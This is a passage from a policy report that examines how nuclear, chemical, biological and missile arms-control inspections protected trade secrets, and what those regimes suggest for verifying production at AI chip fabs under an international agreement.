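Inspectors count the steel cylinders that hold the uranium and weigh a random selection of them. They check the thickness of the steel, then measure the enrichment with a gamma-ray detector held against the outside. They also send samples to a laboratory. At least once a year they verify the whole stock, which at a large plant can take ten inspectors five days.

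Inspectors compare the uranium entering and leaving a plant, both in total and for uranium-235 alone. Suppose a plant receives 1,000 kg of natural uranium, containing 7.1 kg of uranium-235. It might turn this into 123 kg of product at 4% uranium-235 (4.9 kg) and 877 kg of waste at 0.25% (2.2 kg). If the operator diverted 10 kg of the product and replaced it with natural uranium, the total weight would still match, but about a third of a kilogram of uranium-235 would be missing.

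The figures never match perfectly, because every measurement has some error and a little uranium stays in pipes and filters. Durst and colleagues say that the IAEA may ask for further checks as the difference approaches 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched form. If the difference persists, the agency may report an anomaly to its governing board. A plant that takes in 10,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year handles about 71 tonnes of uranium-235. Inspectors there need very accurate scales, because 75 kg is about 0.1% of that amount.

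The calculation doesn't depend on how fast a centrifuge spins or what its rotor is made of, and an inspector could use it at a plant that separated the isotopes in some other way. Accounting can therefore reveal missing uranium without revealing how to build a centrifuge.

Material accounting can still reveal how well the centrifuges perform. Someone who knows the quantities and enrichments of the uranium can calculate how much separation the plant has done, then divide by the number of machines. The result is commercially sensitive, much like a fab's yield. Squassoni and Fite report a criticism of the Hexapartite approach that follows from protecting this figure. The IAEA does not verify what each centrifuge can do, so an operator could understate the plant's capacity and use the rest to enrich undeclared uranium. The records would still balance if they omitted both the feed and the product.

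Swipe samples help inspectors detect enrichment above the declared level. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for microscopic uranium particles and measures their isotopes. Particles enriched to 60% would be hard to explain in a plant that had declared a maximum of 5%, even if the operator had removed the product months earlier. They would not show how much 60% material the plant had made. Swipes would also do little to expose secret production at the declared enrichment, since the particles would look normal.

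At Georges Besse II, a very large plant in southern France, inspectors check for undeclared uranium more directly. Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues (2021), in *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*, describe a system the IAEA has used there since November 2020. Scales under the cylinders record their weight as they fill or empty, and the inspectors' software checks whether the flows balance. If someone connected an undeclared cylinder of feed, its changing weight would show up as an imbalance.

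The operator sends inspectors the weights every ten minutes rather than giving them a direct connection to the scales. More frequent readings might have revealed commercial information or details of the centrifuge technology. One-way hardware also prevents malicious code in the inspectors' computers from reaching the plant. The IAEA now needs 60% fewer person-days of inspection there, although Euratom has not reduced its own effort. Unannounced visits continue, partly to check that the data are genuine.

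### The panels at Resende

Brazil did not take part in the Hexapartite project, and in 2004 it asked for more secrecy than the six participating countries had accepted. Its state nuclear fuel company was preparing to open a plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges designed by the Brazilian navy. When IAEA inspectors visited that spring, panels about two metres high hid the centrifuges. Officials acknowledged concealing parts of the plant and argued that Brazil did not have to disclose every detail of the process, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*.

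Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil wanted to protect an unusual design with two magnetic bearings instead of one. Brazil reportedly feared that two hours would be too short to cover the sensitive parts before each visit. Some critics doubted that the design was worth protecting, saying that Urenco had tried it and found it inefficient. According to Agência Brasil's *Foreign Ministry releases note* (2004), the foreign ministry said that Brazil had complied with international safeguards since 1994 and that nobody had ever questioned this.

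Others suspected that the panels hid where the machines had come from. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* pointed to Karl-Heinz Schaab, an engineer who had worked for a German company that had developed centrifuges for Urenco. German authorities wanted Schaab for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and Brazil had arrested him in 1996. The article cited evidence that he and other experts had also helped Brazil. A Brazilian minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. The panels prevented inspectors from settling the question, and their use was consistent with either account.

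On 19 October, Brazil let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels, the Arms Control Association reported. IAEA technicians returned in mid-November. A Brazilian minister said then that the plant would start up before the end of the year, while the IAEA said it was still assessing the inspection approach (the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*). The agency then accepted a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

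According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil and the IAEA apparently agreed that Brazil could hide the bearings in the first of the plant's four modules but had to redesign the casings for the later ones. In return, the IAEA would get additional seals and surveillance where uranium entered and left the cascades. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006 (Morrison, *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*).

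IAEA officials were reportedly confident in the arrangement, and there is no public evidence that Brazil diverted uranium from Resende. Inspectors could account for the declared uranium and follow the visible pipes, but they were less likely to notice an unusual connection or modification on the machines. They also could not judge whether Brazil had obtained the design illegally. This matters because a country with a secret supplier might have bought machines for a second, undeclared plant.

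A similar dispute could easily arise at a Chinese fab. Covers over the machines might protect the recipe, or they might hide equipment that China had obtained despite export controls. If the agreement dealt only with chip output, China could argue that inspectors had no right to ask where the machines came from. The parties would need to settle this question before the first visit.

Brazil had already opened its enrichment programme to a rival. In 1988 President José Sarney arranged for Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, to tour a sensitive pilot plant. Three years later, the two countries set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. This arrangement is closer to mutual verification between the United States and China than anything in the Hexapartite project. It was easier for Brazil and Argentina, though, because both had returned to civilian rule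 and were giving up military competition. Argentina had also built its own enrichment plant around a different technology, so details of Brazil's centrifuges would have been less immediately useful to it.

### Why a fab is harder to check

An enrichment plant can move uranium or mix it with other uranium but cannot make it disappear, so inspectors can account for it. The same kind of accounting could show how many wafers a chip fab had processed. But a wafer of phone chips weighs practically the same as a wafer of AI processors, so an inspector who had accounted for every wafer still wouldn't know which chips the fab had made. A fab can also easily buy more blank wafers, whereas inspectors can follow uranium between declared sites.

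An enrichment plant makes few products. It turns natural uranium into low-enriched uranium and waste, and enriching uranium above the declared limit is a violation. A large foundry may make hundreds of different chips, and an agreement would probably permit most of them. Its staff can switch from a permitted chip to a prohibited one by loading different masks into the same machines, so an inspector comparing the factory floor with last year's photographs would see no change.

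Chips are also harder to identify than enriched uranium. Uranium isotopes give off characteristic radiation that a detector can pick up through a closed steel cylinder, and an operator cannot make weapons-grade uranium pass for reactor fuel in a laboratory test of its isotopes. To identify a chip with similar confidence, an inspector would have to examine its circuits, which the designer wants to hide. Die size, which the 2025 US foundry rule relies on, is only a partial substitute.

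The table shows which parts of the nuclear method would still be useful.

| Nuclear method | Use at a fab |
|---|---|
| Accounting for material | Useful for the number of wafers, but not for what is on them |
| Unannounced visits | Useful, if inspectors can recognise unfinished chips |
| Photographs under joint seal | Useful for finding new machines, but not a change of product |
| Gamma-ray measurements | No direct equivalent, though inspectors can measure the size of a die |
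| Swipe samples | No equivalent, because permitted and prohibited chips leave similar residues |
| Data at limited intervals | Useful, because daily or weekly totals reveal less than a log of each step |

Unannounced visits might work better at a fab than the comparison so far suggests. A wafer spends three months in production, so if inspectors came at random 12 times a year, an illicit wafer would be in the building for three of their visits on average. With four visits a year, the average would be one. If 5% of the wafers carried prohibited chips and the inspectors examined 60 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one illicit wafer. But they would have to recognise it, and the fab would have to stop all wafers from leaving as soon as it received notice. Otherwise the overhead tracks could carry the evidence away within the two hours.

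Undeclared sites are a greater problem for nuclear inspectors than they would be for chip inspectors. The IAEA expert group estimated that enough centrifuges to make material for a bomb would fit in a good-sized conference room, whereas a new leading-edge fab is very hard to hide. Many countries have accepted an additional protocol to their safeguards agreements, which requires them to declare where they make centrifuge rotor tubes and which enrichment equipment they export. Inspectors may visit those places, but with limits on what they see, similar to managed access under the chemical weapons treaty. A register of lithography machines would likewise track the equipment used to make chips.

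Negotiators of a chip agreement would have to work faster than their nuclear predecessors. The Hexapartite project followed more than ten years of deadlock, and the system at Georges Besse II took 12 years from the first discussions to regular use. Foundries usually introduce a new process generation every two or three years, so an agreement that listed particular machines or production steps could be out of date before inspectors first used it. It would be better to define access by its purpose and let technical staff update the details.

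Planning for inspections before building the fab would also help. Durst and colleagues advise designers of enrichment plants to keep pipes visible and clearly labelled, put secret components inside casings, and shield sensitive displays. Brazil agreed to redesign its casings only after months of argument. A foundry planning a new site could include a separate corridor with windows onto the wafer storage area, so inspectors could choose boxes to examine without walking past the machines. Adding the corridor later might mean stopping production.

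## Chemical plants and the failed biological weapons protocol

Two other industries have told arms-control negotiators that inspectors would expose trade secrets. Chemical companies raised this objection in the 1980s, but by 1997 many were lobbying for a treaty that would open their plants to international inspectors. Drug companies raised the same objection in the 1990s against a proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the protocol in 2001.

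### How chemical companies came to support inspections

Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva, mostly during the 1980s. They had to consider ordinary industry because some ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas are also used in pesticides, inks and flame retardants. Trade associations, including the American Chemical Manufacturers Association, sent experts to explain how plants worked and what records they kept. In 1989 Australia invited officials and company representatives from more than sixty countries to Canberra, where the industry publicly backed a ban.

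The chemical companies had their own reasons to cooperate. Western firms had sold Iraq ingredients for chemical weapons and helped Libya build a plant to make them, and the 1984 Bhopal disaster had already damaged the industry's reputation. Executives probably also expected some kind of regulation and preferred to help write it.

From 1988, governments tested the draft rules at working chemical plants. They generally reported that inspectors could do their job without learning commercially valuable details if both sides agreed beforehand on what the inspectors would see. Britain also held practice inspections at its own military sites to find out what a hostile visitor could learn there. In 1984 the United States had proposed a right to inspect almost any site at very short notice. By 1991 it had decided that this would expose too many American secrets, and the final treaty relies on managed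 access instead.

When the treaty reached the US Senate, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

### What inspectors see at a chemical plant

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some legitimate uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. Companies must also declare plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk. The threshold is 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, according to Britain's Department for Energy Security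 and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

| Inspection | Notice | Usual maximum length | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 plant | 48 hours | 96 hours | Quantities and uses match the declaration, and there are no Schedule 1 chemicals |
| Schedule 3 or other chemical plant | 120 hours | 24 hours | Activities match the declaration, and there are no Schedule 1 chemicals |
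| Challenge inspection of any site | 12 hours before the team reaches the country | 84 hours | A specific accusation |

A routine inspection starts with a briefing from the company. Inspectors then walk round the feed tanks, reactors, pipes and waste treatment, and compare them with the declaration. A plant for nerve agents usually needs corrosion-resistant vessels and very strong ventilation, so inspectors can rule out many possibilities by sight. The company can cover a control panel or withhold a document unrelated to the treaty, but it must still show that it is complying.

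If inspectors want a photograph or a sample, an employee normally takes it while they watch, and the company can keep a duplicate sample. Where possible, inspectors analyse the sample on site with a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its compounds. Because a full result could reveal a secret additive, inspectors can run the software in a "blinded" mode that reports only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty. This mode is an information barrier used in practice, although the company has to trust the software.

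Inspectors can send a sample to an outside laboratory if the on-site result leaves doubt, but at most types of plant they need the host government's agreement. American law prohibits them from sending samples abroad.

OPCW inspectors rarely take samples. The OPCW planned and completed six sampling missions in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). It carried out 200 industry inspections that year, 130 of them at plants making unscheduled chemicals, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). On almost all visits, inspectors relied on observation, documents and interviews.

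Inspectors also rarely visit most plants. In Britain, 66 organisations declared bulk production of organic chemicals in 2025, and the OPCW made three inspections in that category. At that rate, inspectors would visit each organisation once every 22 years on average. A fab could finish an illicit batch of wafers in three months, so it would need far more frequent checks. There are few leading-edge fabs, though, so an inspectorate with the OPCW's workload could visit each of them every month.

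### Keeping what inspectors learn secret

The rules on secrecy are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Inspectors may request only what they need for their task, and may not record unrelated things they happen to notice. Their reports contain only facts relevant to compliance. Photographs and plans that they need for one plant can stay locked up there.

A government can mark any information it provides as confidential. OPCW guidance bases the level of protection on how much damage disclosure could do, including to a company, and how much advantage it could give someone else. Governments also receive at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee gets access to confidential information about activities on their territory.

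A foundry would want stricter terms. OPCW staff have a lasting duty not to disclose secrets, but their individual secrecy agreements end five years after they leave. Samsung's stolen recipe apparently stayed valuable for longer than that. The OPCW also routinely passes each government's annual declarations to the other members. A foundry's output may be secret, so a chip inspectorate might have to keep the figures to itself and tell governments only whether output was within the limit.

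The OPCW accepts no liability if an employee leaks a secret. Its Director-General can discipline the employee and, for serious breaches, waive their immunity so that a court can hear the case. A special commission deals with breaches that involve both a government and the organisation. None of these measures compensates the company. A 1998 American law offers a partial remedy by letting companies seek compensation from the US government for secrets lost through an inspection. Taiwan could make TSMC a similar promise, but it would struggle to put a price on a leading-node recipe.

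### Five thousand inspections

The OPCW carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). It completed another 91 between its council's October session and the following March, and planned 210 for 2026, so the total has probably passed 5,000. The 3,000th took place in August 2015, according to the OPCW (2015), so the pace since then has been about 190 a year. India, where refusing, delaying or obstructing an inspection is an offence, had received 393 by November 2024, according to its National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention.

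When the OPCW reached its 2,000th inspection, its then head, Ahmet Üzümcü, said inspections were "accepted as a norm" in the global chemical industry. He had an interest in saying so, but chemical companies have not seriously campaigned to end them.

No company is publicly known to have lost a trade secret through one of these visits. This is encouraging, but a company might keep quiet about a loss or never trace it to an inspector.

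The best-known confidentiality breach came in 2019, when someone leaked an internal engineering assessment of an alleged chemical attack in Douma during the war in Syria. Investigators appointed by the OPCW concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors, who both disagreed with the organisation's findings about the attack, had broken the confidentiality rules. A secrecy agreement may not restrain an inspector who believes that the inspectorate is hiding the truth, and a chip inspector who thought that officials were ignoring a violation could also break one.

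Hackers may be a greater danger. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had tried to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the organisation blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and an advanced malware campaign. Hackers would try at least as hard to break into a central database about TSMC's fabs, which is a good reason to leave sensitive records at the fab.

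### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover declared plants. A member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere else on another member's territory, and the accused government cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours of the request.

The accused government can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. Until they reach the perimeter, the government itself must record the vehicles that leave. Once the inspectors are inside, the government's staff can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to the chemicals on the treaty's lists. If the staff hide something, they must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is harmless, for example by lifting part of a cover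 or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

The government can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random. Suppose a site has 100 rooms, ten of which contain evidence of a violation. Inspectors who choose 20 have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If all the evidence is in one room, their chance falls to 20%. A fab could move far more wafers in 108 hours than in two hours, which is the notice that enrichment plants get.

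No state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, and there is no sign that one has done so since. In mid-2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania, supported by Guinea-Bissau, used a milder procedure under the same article to ask Sudan about alleged chemical attacks in its civil war. The OPCW's head told the Executive Council in March 2026 that nobody had sent a sufficiently substantiated request for further action, and that staff could not act on their own initiative. The allegations were still unresolved in late November, when *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reported that Sudan was not among Africa's latest members of the council.

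Governments have reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence, could face a retaliatory request, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The longer the procedure goes unused, the more hostile the first request will seem. A chip agreement could instead give each side a fixed number of short-notice visits a year, which it could use without accusing anyone.

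Syria's case shows how much a state can hide when nobody forces it to disclose. OPCW staff had reported gaps in Syria's declaration since 2014. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, they confirmed that it had deliberately left out important parts of its programme, and they now think that more than 100 locations may have been involved. Evidence can still disappear, as a team found in January 2026 when it visited a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders. The OPCW had asked the new authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but Syrian officials said that they had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier.

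### Why the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme, partly inside apparently civilian institutes. In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations of sites and visits to them. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, proposed a compromise text of about 200 pages in March 2001. Under it, a new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites for up to two days, with two weeks' notice. The host would largely have decided what the visitors saw. The organisation could also have investigated suspected violations.

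On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text, saying that it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk".

The second part of that objection came largely from the drug industry. A company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces unusually large amounts of an antibiotic or a protein. The strain contains much of what a competitor would need to make the product, and a visitor who obtained a few living cells could in principle grow as many as a factory needed. Companies also feared that visitors would deduce which drugs were in development, and that a visit by weapons inspectors would alarm the public. PhRMA, the American drug companies' association, opposed random visits but was willing to accept investigations of specific, well-founded suspicions.

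In 1994 Russian inspectors visited two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, under a 1992 agreement between the United States, Britain and Russia. The visits reportedly failed to ease the Russians' suspicions and left American drug companies warier of inspections.

Several governments, including Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, held trial visits at vaccine plants and other biological facilities. Most reported that visitors could judge whether a declaration was accurate, often without taking samples, and that hosts could protect their secrets. But the hosts had volunteered, and the visitors were not trying to steal anything. The United States had done little testing at its own drug plants, although Congress had called for trials.

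Washington had other reasons for rejecting the protocol. It doubted that visits would detect cheating, since a germ-weapons plant can be small and use the same fermenters as a vaccine plant. Iraq had passed off its Al Hakam weapons plant as an animal-feed factory. UN inspectors exposed the programme in 1995 partly through evidence that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium it could not account for. American officials also worried that some countries would use the protocol to weaken export controls, and that visitors would learn too much about American defences against biological attack.

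Some of those defence projects were secret. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that a Pentagon agency had built a small germ-production plant in Nevada from commercially available parts, to see how easily someone could do so unnoticed. The project supported the argument that such plants are hard to detect. It also showed that the government had its own secrets to protect, so its concern for drug companies was probably not decisive.

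The protocol's defenders, among them Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment, replied that hosts would control access and that random visits would not include sampling. They seem to have been right on this point, because a visitor has little chance of taking living cells from a sealed fermenter. They also pointed out that drug companies already admitted health inspectors with much greater powers. That comparison is weaker, since an American health inspector works for the company's own government, and the company needs the inspector's agency to approve its drugs before it can sell them.

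Defenders said the visits were meant to make cheating riskier, not to catch every violation. Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, consulted technical experts and concluded that the proposed teams were too small and their visits too short. Negotiators had limited the visits partly to reassure companies and governments with secrets, which let critics argue that the visits would find nothing. An agreement on fabs could face the same problem if each concession to TSMC gave sceptics in Washington or Beijing another reason to call it useless.

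### Which industry does chipmaking resemble?

The chemical treaty had advantages that the biological protocol lacked.

| | Chemical industry | Drug industry |
|---|---|---|
| Telling permitted work from forbidden | Lists of chemicals and often distinctive equipment | The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon |
| What a sample reveals | Inspectors can limit the result to matches with a list | Living cells may contain much of the production method |
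| Companies' interest in a treaty | Better reputation, uniform rules and secure exports | Little to gain, and a risk of bad publicity |
| Penalty for staying outside | Loss of trade in some chemicals | Nothing comparable |

Finished AI chips are more like chemicals than drugs, because inspectors can recognise them fairly easily. Inside the fab, permitted and prohibited chips are hard to tell apart, so the comparison with drugs is closer. This is a reason to check chips when they leave the fab or after packaging.

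A chip sample also reveals less than a living cell, because nobody can grow more chips from it. An unfinished wafer is more sensitive than a finished chip because it exposes layers that later steps cover or change. Inspectors could use something like the OPCW's blinded software to measure a die and report only whether it exceeded an agreed limit.

Chipmakers' incentives currently look more like drug companies' than chemical companies', because foundries have little to gain from an agreement. One that relaxed export controls might win over Nvidia and ASML, which want to sell more to China. It would do less for TSMC, whose recipe would be at greater risk. Chemical companies' interests also differed, but many of them made both the products the treaty would regulate and the exports it would protect.

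Penalties are harder to judge. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and only four states remain outside: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. A ban on selling lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory to countries outside a chip agreement could hurt even more, since so few companies make them. But the United States and its allies already deny China EUV machines, so China would not lose access to them by staying out. An agreement would need to offer China some access in return for joining. China could also retaliate against any penalty by restricting rare earths.

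Chipmakers' consent may matter less if governments become frightened enough of AI to order their companies to admit inspectors. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include chip-factory inspections among ten ways to check compliance with an international AI agreement. They expect governments' willingness to accept intrusive methods to depend on how much they distrust each other and how seriously they take AI's risks. A government that ordered inspections would still need the companies' engineers to explain what to cover and which records could be falsified, and hostile companies could make that very slow.

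Negotiators could start with trial inspections at older fabs, well before there is a treaty to sign. Experienced process engineers would play the inspectors and try to learn as much as they could. The fab's own staff would then judge how much of what the engineers learned a competitor could use.

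## Missile factories and nuclear warheads: checking without seeing inside

When the United States and the Soviet Union began checking each other's missile plants in 1988, they kept inspectors outside the factories so that the inspectors would have little chance of learning how the factories worked. Scientists from both countries have also tried to confirm that a sealed object is a nuclear warhead without learning its design.

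### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union had assembled one of them, the SS-20, at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and wanted to keep making the SS-25 there, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-25 had a third stage, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres for the SS-20's.

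Each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years, but the inspectors could not go inside. The Americans went to Votkinsk, and the Soviets went to a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The United States offered Magna mainly so that both countries would be under inspection.

The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, set the rules for Votkinsk's main gate. Sensors monitored up to two other exits.

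1. Before a large, heavy shipment reached the gate, the plant had to declare whether it contained a missile.
2. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light to carry an SS-20 or that missile's longest stage, they had to let it go.
3. If a vehicle was big enough but the plant said it held no missile, the inspectors could look inside. Soviet staff then had to show that any large container or covered object was harmless.
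4. If the plant declared a missile, the inspectors could measure its canister and scan the contents. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and look at the missile, which stayed inside.

The size rule exempted most vehicles from inspection. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether a cargo was larger than the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. They had no electronic equipment at the gate for the first few months.

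Opening eight canisters a year would not have been enough on its own. Suppose Votkinsk had shipped 100 missiles in a year and ten of them were disguised SS-20s. Inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have had about a 58% chance of finding at least one. If only one missile had been an SS-20, the chance would have been 8%. The Americans therefore wanted to scan every missile.

Both sides also limited what the inspectors could learn or do. Escorts examined the inspectors' equipment when it entered the country and could impound anything the treaty's checks did not require. An inspector and an escort both signed each measurement. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the inspectors reported only facts and left governments to judge whether the other side had complied.

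Outside working hours, the Americans at Votkinsk lived in a compound of about 2.5 acres beside the plant. They had to ask 24 hours ahead for permission to leave, which they did not always get, and they always had an escort. A fab operator worried that inspectors might recruit its engineers could ask for similar restrictions, though it might then be hard to find people willing to work as inspectors.

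### The quarrel over the X-ray scanner

The American scanner, called CargoScan, was an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar. Inspectors used it to measure the length and diameter of a missile's second stage. Soviet negotiators had proposed letting the Americans use imaging devices. But Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents, equipment and operating procedures, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts, and the X-ray source was not in place until January 1990.

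In February the Americans declared CargoScan ready, but Soviet officials disagreed. They objected to the procedures for storing its magnetic tapes, operating it jointly and protecting people from radiation. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalled in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the officials also worried about how the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and which design details they might reveal.

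On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The two sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound while their governments talked. On 9 March the plant's officials said they would move it out unscanned. The American commander protested and asked them to open the canister, which they did. Lifflander and the other inspectors shone their flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25. Two more railcars left that day without a scan, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister.

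Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures. CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

The Soviet Union had accepted scanning in principle, but a dispute over tapes and procedures still stopped it. A chip agreement would have to specify who keeps a scanner's data and what happens while the scanner is out of service. At Votkinsk, inspectors could open the canister instead. Delays would also cost a fab money. Staff at the Soviet plant told the Americans that it owed $27,000 in fines for late delivery.

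### Two decades of counting missiles

American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009. Because the 1991 START treaty limited long-range missiles, the United States needed them to count SS-25s as well as look for SS-20s.

Before START, the United States relied mainly on satellites to estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union was making. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that satellites could not watch a plant all the time, and analysts struggled to tell which vehicles carried missiles. Under START, inspectors at the gate could count the missiles accurately. They also recorded each new missile's serial number, which other inspectors could later check at Russian bases. Russia would therefore have risked discovery whenever it mixed secretly built missiles with declared ones.

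The Congressional Research Service did not think these measures would have stopped a determined effort to make and hide some extra missiles. Inspectors at Votkinsk could not see what other plants were making, or find missiles the Soviet Union had hidden before inspections began. An agreement on chips would have the same gap if China or the United States stockpiled chips before the first inspection.

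Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the verification of the INF, START and New START treaties. This is good evidence that verification worked, although a successful deception might still be secret. The United States said it left the INF Treaty in 2019 because Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile. The missile came from a different manufacturer, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

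RIA Novosti (2009) reported that Russian inspectors left Utah in 2001, after the last American long-range missiles had come off the production line. Russia was still under inspection at its Votkinsk plant but had no American plant to inspect in return. AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009) cited reports that Washington had wanted to stay at Votkinsk and Moscow had refused. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009), the Bush administration had already agreed in November 2008 to leave. Both accounts could be true if the Obama administration tried to reopen the question.

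The replacement treaty, New START, had no permanent inspectors at factory gates. Instead, Russia had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the plant, and both countries extended serial numbers to all the missiles and heavy bombers the treaty limited. The United States could accept less monitoring partly because it had already counted Russian missiles for 15 years. A chip agreement might also need its strictest checks at the start, when each side knows least about the other's production.

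### Why neither side trusts the other's detector

Missiles are large, and the inspectors at Votkinsk needed to know only a few of their dimensions. Warheads are harder to check. A country required by treaty to dismantle 1,000 warheads might hand over convincing fakes and keep the real ones. An inspector could detect a fake by measuring the radiation that comes out of it or passes through it, but the same measurement could reveal the design of a real warhead.

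With an information barrier, the inspector sees only a green light for a pass or a red one for a fail. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes two ways to decide the result. The device can check agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. This does not require a secret reference measurement, but the owner knows exactly what a fake must contain to pass. The device can instead compare the object with a template, a detailed measurement of a warhead that the inspector already believes to be real. A template is much harder to fool, but someone has to establish that the warhead used to make it is genuine.

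The warhead's owner will usually keep the device between visits and could rig it to show green every time. If the inspecting party builds it, the owner will suspect a hidden memory or radio transmitter. So before each inspection, the owner needs to know that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector needs to know that it works. Afterward, the owner won't let the inspector take the device apart, because it may still contain secret data.

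From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on attribute checks for plutonium under the Trilateral Initiative. At Los Alamos in 2000, American scientists showed a Russian delegation a system that tested a secret weapon component behind an information barrier. Britain and Norway later built an information barrier together from fairly simple parts, so that specialists from both countries could understand all of it. None of these projects led to routine inspections of warheads.

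One remedy is to make several copies of the device and let the inspector choose among them at random. Suppose the owner supplies ten. The inspector takes five home to dismantle and picks one of the other five for the inspection. If the owner has rigged a single copy, the inspector has only a 10% chance of using it and a 50% chance of taking it home. If the owner has rigged all ten, the inspector has five chances to find out. But this works only if dismantling the device would reveal the tampering, and a hardware Trojan in one of its chips might be almost impossible to find.

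Princeton researchers have tried to avoid that problem by building a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early Apple computers. It has only about 3,500 transistors, so specialists can examine it fairly thoroughly, and its makers had no reason to rig it for cheating in arms control decades later.

### A warhead test that records no secret

Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston, physicists at Princeton, and Boaz Barak, a cryptographer, wanted a test in which nobody would make a secret measurement, so there would be none to hide. They illustrated the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags of 60 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing them. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one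 bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If those buckets already held 437 marbles each, Bob now counts 497 in both, so he knows that the bags match but not how many marbles were in them.

In Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), neutrons take the place of marbles. A machine fires them through the warhead at a row of detectors. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the detectors record a kind of X-ray picture. The detectors are glass tubes of gel full of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles stay in the gel, so the owner can put some there before the test, which is called preloading.

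Suppose each detector would collect 100 bubbles if nothing stood in front of it. The owner preloads each detector with the number of bubbles that a real warhead would prevent. The table shows three detectors.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded bubbles | 30 | 60 | 10 |
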